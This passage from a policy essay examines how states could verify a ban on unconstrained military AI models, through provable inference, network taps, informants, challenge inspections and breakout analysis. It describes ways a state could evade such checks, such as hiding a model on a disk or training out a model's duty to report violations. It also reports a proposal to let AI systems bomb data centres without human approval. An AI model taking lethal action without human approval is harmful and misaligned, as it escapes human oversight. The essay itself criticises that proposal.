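3. The computer expresses the whole calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that some set of weights both matches the commitment and satisfies the equations.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

This would solve the confidentiality problem that re-running creates. Inspectors from B could put their five thousand crisis scenarios to A's model and demand a proof with each refusal. Later they could demand proofs for a random sample of the model's everyday answers. If all the proofs matched one commitment, B would know that the model in use was the one it had tested, and A would never have to hand over the file.

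Anthropic mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use of the technology. Commercial uses may matter more for whether anyone builds it, since *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers want protection against insiders who might tamper with their models.

Generating the proofs still takes a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so proving an answer that took one second of GPU time would take more than a minute. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself speaks of "intermediate progress".

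Solberg, whose Sable is a rival system, describes in more detail what FlashProve proves. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, and each proof took up about 18.8 megabytes. By default, a proof covers only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check how the software randomly chose between words, and if an operator cuts a reply short, the shortened version passes as complete. The developers used Lean to prove that the mathematical protocol is sound, but they have only tested the programs that carry it out, not proved them correct.

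Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply ends. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. For a model with 32 billion weights and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about six cents. But Sable's proofs leak a little information about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal its weights. Although this is harmless for an open-weight model, it is unacceptable for a military one, so A would need something closer to FlashProve.

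Both systems also require a slightly different model. They replace the usual approximate arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. In Solberg's tests on one model, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's 86% of the time. In tests of two other models, the whole-number versions did nearly as well as the originals on standard exams. Armed forces would have to run the whole-number version in their operations, because a proof about that version does not apply to any other.

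An 80-fold computing overhead for proofs is less of an obstacle if inspectors ask for proofs of only a sample of answers. A site that set aside 1% of its capacity could prove about one answer in 8,000, or 1,250 of the ten million it might produce in a month. Those proofs would almost certainly catch at least one false answer if 1% of answers were false, and would have a 71% chance of doing so if 0.1% were. The operator would have to hand over a hash of every answer before learning which ones the inspectors had picked. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose using sampling within the proofs themselves to reduce the computation they need.

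Provable inference, however, checks correctness. It establishes that an answer came from the committed model, but only for answers that A presents. A could prove all ten million of its logged answers while sixteen other chips in the same hall ran the file from the disk. To find the answers from those chips, inspectors would still need taps on the cables and a rule that A must be able to supply a proof for any message that leaves a rack. Proofs and taps would work well together, because taps reveal answers that A has not logged, and proofs show which model produced an answer without exposing it to B.

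### Allowing only inference

In the second half of 2026, people working on verification debated whether an agreement should begin with a simpler rule that monitored chips may only run approved models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as a set of mechanisms for establishing that chips follow this rule. The alternative is to allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, which Lui considers arguably more technically demanding. *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim one country might prove to another.

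Supporters emphasise speed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers several crude measures, including wiping memory every few minutes and re-running enough output to keep any hidden channel below 0.01%. It argues that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that finding a way around them would take at least a year, unless AI greatly sped up the research. Governments could use that year to develop better methods. However, no prototype yet reaches the required thresholds, and Amodo's memory wipe takes a day, while the proposal calls for one every few minutes.

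The rule is also easier to state and to check. Inspectors would need only a short list of approved files and would not have to judge whether a complicated training run had a permitted purpose. An operator could not defend an unexplained job as research. Kimpson argues similarly that, in power monitoring, unusual behaviour is hard to recognise when an operator may do almost anything, but that anything undeclared counts as an anomaly if the operator has to declare every kind of work. Inspectors would then investigate the anomaly before drawing any conclusion, because it may have a legitimate explanation, such as an honest mistake.

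Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into this work, but does not oppose it. Tools that can only confirm that no training is taking place would be of little use if governments decided that some training had to continue, for instance to make models safer or correct their faults. Companies whose business depends on better models would also press for exceptions, and each exception would bring back the harder problem.

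Another difficulty is that inference can contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts many problems and a program adjusts the weights according to how well it did. The attempts are inference, and they can take up most of the computing. Declared chips running an approved model could therefore produce training material for a much smaller hidden cluster. This is why supporters of the rule want to limit what leaves the racks as well as what runs on them.

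Some people think governments don't need to wait for any of this equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing human inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to their records, code and computing data.

An inference-only rule would help State B mainly because it allows only "approved models". Most of the quick measures are meant to stop training, but A's unconstrained model is already trained. A ban on training at known sites would stop A from improving the model there, but A could still run it unless inspectors also checked which file was in memory or which model had produced each answer.

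The thresholds would have to be stricter too. A hidden channel of 0.01% is probably too narrow for training, which moves enormous amounts of data. But a site with 10,000 H100s could produce about 18 billion tokens a day at the rate measured for Kimi K2. If an unconstrained model could send out 0.01% of that unnoticed, it could send more than a million words a day, and a plan for disabling an air-defence network might need only a few thousand.

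All these methods require A to let a rival's equipment into the buildings where it runs its military AI. Governments may well accept taps and memory wipes in commercial data centres but exempt military ones on grounds of secrecy. B could then be confident about what nearly all of A's declared chips were running, but know nothing about the sixteen most likely to be running the file from the disk.

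## Insiders, records and inspections on demand

A model stored on a disk uses no chips and almost no electricity, so checks on buildings and workloads cannot reveal it. But someone saved the file, possibly on another person's orders, and either of them may have written about it. Inspectors could learn of the disk from these people or their records, and then ask to search a particular building.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

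Baker and colleagues describe three ways a violation can come to light through insiders. Insiders can report it deliberately, they can give it away by accident in an interview, or a rival's intelligence agencies can learn of it from them. None of this requires new technology, so governments could start at short notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and can test many kinds of claim.

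The best-established informant programmes are domestic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But those informants report a company to their own government. An officer who told state B about state A's disk would be reporting a government to its rival, which most countries treat as espionage or treason. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The Iraqi defector Hussein Kamel was killed after he returned to Iraq.

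Baker and colleagues therefore try to make informants impossible to pick out:

1. Inspectors guard a building of their own near the workplace, because the state may be watching employees' phones and computers.
2. The state has to send the relevant staff there regularly. Every visit lasts equally long, so nobody attracts attention by going or by staying late.
3. Employees read the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's officials can see.
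4. Employees tell the inspectors in private whether the declaration matches what they know.

Employees who read the declaration may recognise evidence of a violation that they didn't know they had. For example, a technician who replaced parts in a rack every week in March would notice if the declaration listed that rack as switched off that month.

The state could send impostors or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors can check the publications of the people it sends, test their knowledge and consider whether the number of staff is normal for such a site. Anyone sent to deceive the inspectors could instead tell them about the deception.

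The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* forbids retaliation against informants and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and requires the parties to offer asylum and safe passage. A government might accept these protections for the staff of AI companies, but it is hard to imagine one letting an officer leave for a rival country with military secrets.

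The draft treaty also allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. This would undo much of the protection, because few people would accuse their government in front of its representative. In Iraq in 2002–03, many scientists refused to talk to inspectors without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room.

Inspectors also have to guard against false reports. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented it to the Security Council in February 2003. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for allegations that inspectors can confirm independently.

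### How the chance of a leak grows

A secret is harder to keep if more people know it. If each of *N* people has a probability *q* of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, then:

*chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − q)^N*

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for some well-known models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. The table compares a project the size of GPT-4 with two smaller groups.

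| People who know | *q* = 0.1%, one year | *q* = 0.1%, five years | *q* = 1%, one year | *q* = 1%, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| 287 | 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the right value of *q*, and the assumption of independence is doubtful in a military programme, whose members have passed the same vetting, live under the same surveillance and probably share a belief that the work is justified. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be disciplined, with a *q* of 0.01%, or demoralised, with a *q* of 1.99%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a leak among 287 people in a year falls from 94% to about 51%, because a disciplined programme hardly ever leaks.

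Iraq's enrichment programme employed about 27,000 people. If each had independently had only a 0.01% chance of leaking per year (*q*), the chance of at least one leak in any given year would have been 93%. Yet the IAEA had no hard information about the programme until 1991, although some people may have talked.

Storing a copy takes very few people. In state A, hundreds of engineers know that the model once existed without its restraints, because they saved checkpoints throughout its training. Only the people who kept a checkpoint need to know that it survived, perhaps an engineer, an officer and the person who gave the order. If A wanted to test the model and connect it to a command network, it would need dozens more people, and a leak would become much more likely.

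AI may shrink these groups further by taking over engineering work. Baker and colleagues mention a possible remedy: requiring AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could train this behaviour out of its models, as it could any other restraint, but it would need people to do the training.

### Watching researchers and their records

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and the paper asks how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research. It lists 28 measures, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Scher puts these in order of priority, based on an informal assessment of their costs and benefits:

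1. whistleblowers;
2. intelligence on people and organisations already considered high-risk, including their hiring and chip rentals;
3. intelligence to identify such people and organisations in the first place;
4. interviews with researchers and officials;
5. international search warrants and inspections;
6. public statements by leaders that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders;
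7. polygraphs and other lie detection;
8. sting operations, in which investigators might pose as recruiters for a secret project.

Polygraphs deserve their low ranking because, when few people know about a hidden project, most of those flagged would know nothing about it. Suppose ten out of 10,000 researchers know about the project, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag eight people who know about the project and 999 who do not. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

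Watching researchers is feasible because there are few of them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. *An International Agreement* puts the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000 and proposes keeping track of where people with the relevant experience work. If thirty specialists left their jobs in the same month and stopped publishing, a rival would want to know why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to warn that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

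People can be easier to monitor than the computing they use. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A search for buildings would not find a cluster that small. But Scher expects this advantage to disappear once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need only chips.

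These measures would help B less against the disk, because an engineer can keep an old checkpoint without changing jobs or giving up publishing.

Written records may last longer than people's willingness to talk. Scher points out that research is difficult and researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. In Baghdad in 1991, inspectors proved that Iraq had worked on a nuclear bomb by finding the office files. An AI agreement could require organisations to keep research records in a cryptographically signed ledger and show parts of it on request. Nobody could then alter an old entry unnoticed, and inspectors could look for missing entries by comparing the ledger with invoices, repair records and staff interviews.

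### Challenge inspections

Inspectors who receive a tip need the right to follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains the strongest such right in any global treaty. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out.

The OPCW must give the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request. Monitoring of vehicles leaving the site begins no later than 12 hours after the team arrives. The state has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let it into the site. The state cannot refuse, but it may protect secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers.

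No state had ever used this right by June 2026, when Scher's paper appeared. One reason is that only a state can start the process. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) called the allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan a serious concern but said the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. The governments involved were discussing the matter under the treaty article that provides for challenge inspections, but had not requested one.

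Governments also have reasons not to request an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the evidence for it may expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can call the result proof of innocence, even if it moved the weapons beforehand. It may also demand an inspection in return. The United States has accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme but has never requested a challenge inspection there.

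A 2013 decision let inspectors in Syria visit other sites that member states named, which reduced the need for a formal challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) nevertheless argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018. Instead, they launched air strikes a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma.

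*An International Agreement* models its challenge inspections on the chemical treaty but shortens the timetable. The inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting state and the inspected state would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

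The draft treaty weakens this right by requiring its Executive Council to approve inspections by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. An agreement between two rivals would need a similar rule.

An annual allowance of inspections could make each one seem less like an accusation if both sides expected to use it. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year, and they used them routinely for a decade, though only at declared bases. But even 20 a year would be far too few for a general search. If analysts found 5,000 suspicious buildings in satellite images, visiting them all would take 250 years. Inspectors would need an informant or other evidence to choose which to visit.

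### What a search could find

Suppose an informant names the building where A keeps the disk, and A has to open the building to inspectors within 24 hours. In that time, a ten-gigabit connection could send about a hundred one-terabyte models elsewhere without a guard at the gate noticing. If the disk was encrypted, an officer could instead destroy the key, which takes seconds and leaves the contents looking like random data. If it wasn't encrypted, specialists can sometimes recover deleted files, but not ones that have been overwritten.

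Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding a large number of chips. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so clearing a site of 10,000 chips would mean moving about 160 tonnes through a watched gate in a day. Even if A managed it, inspectors would see a hall with 10 megawatts of power and cooling but no servers, much like the stripped buildings at Tarmiya in Iraq.

Two servers are a harder case because they would fit in a van. A would have to move them out before guards began searching vehicles, so watching the exits early matters more than getting inspectors inside early. If the servers stayed, A could wipe them and describe them as ordinary office equipment. Inspectors could compare their serial numbers with the chip registry, ask for the purchase records and separately interview the people who maintained them. An unregistered server would itself be a violation,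 whatever was on it.

An agreement that copied the chemical treaty's secrecy rules would deny inspectors some of this evidence, because the inspected state could log off its computers before the inspectors saw them. Scher suggests international search warrants that cover files and computers as well as buildings, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Armed forces would probably resist this more than any other kind of access.

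### Syria's undeclared weapons

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, under threat of American air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The chemicals that left the country in 2014 were all destroyed, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 facilities.

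OPCW staff soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 questions about the declaration since 2014, of which Syria had settled only seven. The others concerned potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. OPCW investigators also blamed Assad's forces for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes from the attacks that Syria had either held back some sarin or started making it again. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, but Syria declared neither.

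For a decade, inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was incomplete but could not find the missing weapons. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in and gave them documents, and experts from the old programme agreed to interviews. By May 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared, and its staff had visited more than 20.

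That month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites. Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. The inspectors also found hexamine, a stabiliser. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, calls it a technical signature that linked the government's forces to both attacks.

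The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the access and documents provided by the new government had made the discovery possible, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026). The French delegate warned that the find was only beginning to reveal how much Assad had hidden, while the Russian delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW had assigned blame. By October, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

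Insiders and records were very valuable in Syria, but mostly after the government they could expose had fallen. Before that, a challenge inspection would have required a depot's address, and the people who knew the addresses had strong reasons to keep quiet.

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence between a tip and an inspection. In August 2025, experts from Assad's programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW postponed its visit because the area was unsafe, and asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a local scrapyard. Inspectors found metal parts there that may have come from the cylinders. They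 would have even less to examine if the evidence had been on a disk that was then wiped.

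## How much doubt an agreement can bear

None of these methods can rule out a hidden model, so the parties to an agreement have to decide how much doubt they will accept. Governments have negotiated over this before. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Washington wanted inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

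State B must judge how large a hidden capability in state A would have to be to matter, and how soon B would need to find it.

### A significant quantity for AI

The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium because the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes and a first bomb is a large step for any state. An AI threshold would also need to be measurable by inspectors and stay valid for years. The obvious candidates are a number of chips, running copies or months of advantage.

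Chips are the easiest to measure, and the parties could adopt the scale that Baker and colleagues start from, thousands of chips running for months. But a fixed number of chips would go out of date as algorithms improve, unlike the eight-kilogram threshold for plutonium. A cluster that is harmless when the parties sign may be dangerous ten years later.

The number of running copies is closer to what B fears. If the parties decided that a thousand hidden copies would matter, inspectors could work out how many chips to look for and revise the figure as hardware improves. A thousand copies of a model the size of Kimi K2 would need 16,000 H100s or, with a more compact version of the model, 4,000 B200s. Memory would be a steadier unit than chips. The H100s have about 1,280 terabytes in total and the B200s about 720, so the memory requirement falls by less than half while the number of chips falls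 by three-quarters.

However, a state's capability grows steadily with the number of copies, with no jump at the thousandth. A state with 900 copies has nine-tenths of what it would have with a thousand, whereas a state with 7 kilograms of plutonium may have too little for a bomb. The right threshold also depends on the task, and for some cyberattacks it is a single copy.

A hidden project's advantage could be measured in months, by how far it could get ahead of everyone else or how slowly it would fall behind. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open questions about the *AI 2040* scenario, estimates that ten times less compute would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In that scenario, the declared projects have about 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one. If Larsen's ratio holds across a gap that wide, the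 hidden project would be about 60 times slower and would cover in a year what the declared projects cover in six days. At the ends of the interval, it would be 18 or 120 times slower.

Advantage in months is a good measure of the danger of losing a race, but it does not capture the danger of state A's disk. The model on the disk is as capable as the declared one, so its advantage is zero months. It is dangerous because it will carry out orders that the declared model refuses.

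It therefore seems best to use the number of copies to decide what matters, and memory or chips to decide what to look for. The parties would set the number of copies by convention and revise it every year or so. It would not cover tasks for which one copy is enough.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, would reject the whole exercise. It argues that Washington and Beijing make a category error when they treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a fair objection to a cap on "AI", which has no unit, but a weaker one to a limit on hidden computing, because the think tank itself names compute as something states compete over, and inspectors can count chips.

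### Combining imperfect checks

Suppose B relies on three checks to find a hidden programme of the agreed size. Chip records would expose it with a probability of 50%, a search for buildings with 40% and informants with 30%. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21*

The inspections miss 21% of hidden programmes. If B initially put the chance of a programme at 20%, finding nothing lowers it to 5.0%, according to the formula for null results.

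Now suppose that in a fifth of cases a single act of concealment defeats all three checks. A might build the site inside an old military tunnel, for instance, with smuggled chips and a small crew who live there. In the other four-fifths the checks work as before, so the share they miss is:

*0.2 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.368*

The three checks together now miss about 37% of programmes, and B's suspicion after the same null result is 8.4%. Some of the increase arises because each check is now weaker on average. But even if the checks did well enough in other cases to keep their overall detection rates at 50%, 40% and 30%, together they would still miss 29%.

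B might try to make up for this by adding checks. The table shows what happens if B doubles the set by adding three more with the same detection rates.

| Checks | Hidden programmes missed | Suspicion after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 21% | 5.0% |
| Three, with a shared weakness | 37% | 8.4% |
| Six, independent | 4% | 1.1% |
| Six, with a shared weakness | 24% | 5.6% |
| Any number, with a shared weakness | at least 20% | at least 4.8% |

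B can be less confident with six checks that share a weakness than with three checks without a shared weakness. Adding more checks with the same weakness can't reveal the 20% of programmes that escape them all, so B would do better to look for one check that the tunnel does not defeat.

Baker and colleagues treat chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as six "largely independent" layers of verification. They argue that states could eventually be confident in such a system because each layer, once fully built, could verify compliance alone, and the others would cover its weak points. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of the answers still need years of engineering.

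Some of the layers probably share weaknesses. A cluster of unregistered chips would have no taps, sensors or trusted software, so it would escape all three at once. A tiny, loyal crew would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The number of independent layers may therefore be closer to three than six. Still, monitoring chips and questioning people work well together because they fail for different reasons.

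*Verification for International AI Governance* also expects combinations of tools to work, and it starts from four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armed forces use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to govern even that work. Its main scheme would put purpose-built devices in data centres and have a jointly verified data centre analyse the results without exposing secrets. But if training can be spread out so easily, rules also have to cover small data centres, which are the hardest to find.

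Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden capacity decides whether an agreement holds, because inspectors have no last resort against a site that nobody has found. For other problems, they argue, a last resort exists. If inspectors can't tell what a known site is computing, they can cut its power, and if they lose track of new chips, governments can stop the factories. But a government might well refuse to let inspectors switch off its military computers, even at a known site.

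Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, is more hopeful in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He estimates that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and argues that a covert project could not keep pace with the rest. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, the other 1% is 500,000. Most of those chips surely belong to ordinary small users. But together they could run about 31,000 copies of Kimi K2, so 99% coverage may be enough to keep a covert project from winning a research race but not enough to resolve B's worry about a hidden force.

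### How much suspicion is too much

Whether B can live with a suspicion of 8.4% depends on what it would lose by staying in the agreement and what it would lose by leaving. Let *P* be the probability that A has a hidden programme. Let *L* be B's loss if A has one while B keeps its promise, and *M* its loss if the agreement ends and both sides run unconstrained models. If B counts an agreement that both sides keep as no loss, it should stay as long as:

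*P × L < M*

If B's suspicion is 5.0%, it should stay unless being cheated would be more than 20 times as bad as having no agreement. At 8.4%, the limit is about 12 times. No government can put reliable figures on *L* and *M*, but the inequality still shows how to make doubt bearable. Better detection lowers *P*, and reducing what a cheat can gain lowers *L*.

Panda and McKeon warn against planning for the worst case. They acknowledge that the graver a technology's consequences, the harder it is for governments to set the worst scenario aside, and that American planners never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can lead to costly responses. In the terms used here, a worst-case planner treats *P* as certain or *L* as unlimited, so no inspection system is good enough.

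Leaving the agreement has a worst case too. If B withdraws because A might be running unconstrained models, A has no further reason to restrain the models it declared, and B has turned an 8.4% risk into a near certainty. Worst-case planners have a better argument where one hidden copy could help disarm B in a single strike, because *L* might then be more than 12 times *M*. It is hard to see how *L* could be that large for most other military uses of AI.

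### Breakout

Even without hidden chips, A could load the model from the disk onto its declared chips, either after the agreement collapses or by breaking it without warning. In nuclear policy, a sudden move of this kind is called breakout. It worries inspectors because the state has already done the slow work, openly or not, and only a short final step remains.

| Final step | Time needed |
|---|---|
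| Turning spent fuel into plutonium bomb parts | 1–3 months |
| Turning highly enriched uranium into bomb parts | 1–3 weeks |
| Training a model with 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents | about 29 days |
| Loading a stored one-terabyte model onto declared chips | minutes |

The IAEA can check unused highly enriched uranium once a month and still hope to raise the alarm in time for governments to act. An AI agreement that limited training could work to a similar timetable, because a large run takes weeks. Daley says a system provides information but no warning if it catches a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore wants evidence from monitored chips during training, and a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

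There is no comparable interval for a stored model. Inspectors would have to check the declared chips continuously, and even an instant alarm would leave B only minutes before the first copy was running. B's real warning time is the time A needs to connect the model to its forces and learn to rely on it. This time could be short if A has practised in secret on a few chips.

B can limit the damage by fine-tuning its own models to remove the refusals. If that takes two weeks, A has a two-week head start, which would matter a great deal in a surprise attack and much less in a long war. Deleting old checkpoints can lengthen that head start, because if both states delete theirs in front of inspectors and A keeps a secret copy, B needs longer to catch up than if it had kept its own.

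### Limiting the gain from cheating

The AI Futures Project recommends ensuring that neither side would gain from breakout. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". As Davidson (2026) describes it in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages to continue. China puts its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side detects a violation, it stops the messages and destroys the other's data centres.

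The scenario needs something this drastic because it holds back software while hardware keeps growing. On Davidson's figures, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster, it would be 25 times faster in 2033, when a year's progress could take two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, when it could take less than a day. One reader of Davidson's essay objected that a year could not shrink to a day because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. That seems right, but even a month would leave rivals little time to react.

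Kokotajlo said in the interview that the aim is to return everyone to roughly where they were before the deal if it breaks down. Each country keeps about as much compute in storage, out of its rival's reach, as it had at the start. Only the data centres built afterwards would be destroyed.

Davidson supports the basic logic of the plan but doubts that the threat would work:

- Detection has to take less than a few days, against a state that may have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring.
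- Destruction has to be just as fast, although the cheat may have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend its data centres.
- The other side has to go through with it, at enormous cost to itself.

Davidson worries most about the last of these. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because neither side wants to fire first and suffer retaliation. Here the same reluctance would protect the United States after it cheated, since China would hesitate to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. Destroying them would also not make the two sides equal. The United States could have copied its new model elsewhere by then, and its advantage in stored chips would be ten to one, compared with less than two to one before. To stop a rapid recovery, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical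 economy.

Davidson's suggested fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would defeat the purpose of the agreement between states A and B, which is to stop AI systems from starting attacks. It would also contradict what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no equally clear signal shows that a rival's AI research has become dangerous, and experts would disagree about whether it had. A state could also use its power over its rival's computers for unrelated ends, for example if its own economy depended less on AI. A member of the scenario's team who co-wrote it replied that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and would welcome a better procedure,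 but that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation.

The messages to continue would help B more than the bombs would. If A's declared chips needed a new message from B every hour to keep running, A could use them for at most an hour after B noticed the breakout and stopped sending. After that, the disk would be useful only on hidden chips. But a severed cable could disable A's military computers just as quickly, and B could stop the messages an hour before launching an attack of its own. Neither government is likely to give its enemy that power. The arrangement might be acceptable for commercial data centres, which hold most of the chips.

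Larsen mentions a simpler alternative, "GPU arms control", under which countries would limit their stock or supply of AI chips as they once limited missiles. Fewer declared chips would mean fewer copies on the day of a breakout. The limit would have to cover the whole country, because a government in a war could take over civilian data centres. Davidson also leans towards holding back hardware and letting software improve slowly, but notes that better software would leak to covert projects more easily than hardware.

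B can also lower *L* without A's consent. It can repair flaws in its air-defence software, keep its nuclear forces off connected networks and disperse them so that no single strike could destroy them all. A would then have less to gain from a hidden model, however many copies it could run.

### Better detection and more secrets

It might seem that engineers could shrink the remaining doubt year by year until both governments were satisfied. Daley argues that better monitoring can instead make an agreement harder to reach, through a loop:

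1. The access that shows whether a state is complying also reveals its secrets, so the state restricts it.
2. Restricted access leaves more doubt.
3. Opponents of the agreement point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the state more afraid of espionage.

Advances in AI speed up this loop. A good analyst could infer how often a company runs experiments from a series of seemingly harmless reports on how busy its chips are, and outages would show how reliable a country's computing is. The state also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same records with the software available in ten years.

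Daley takes the third step from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would follow if the state were caught. A similar dispute could easily arise over small hidden data centres in a debate about AI.

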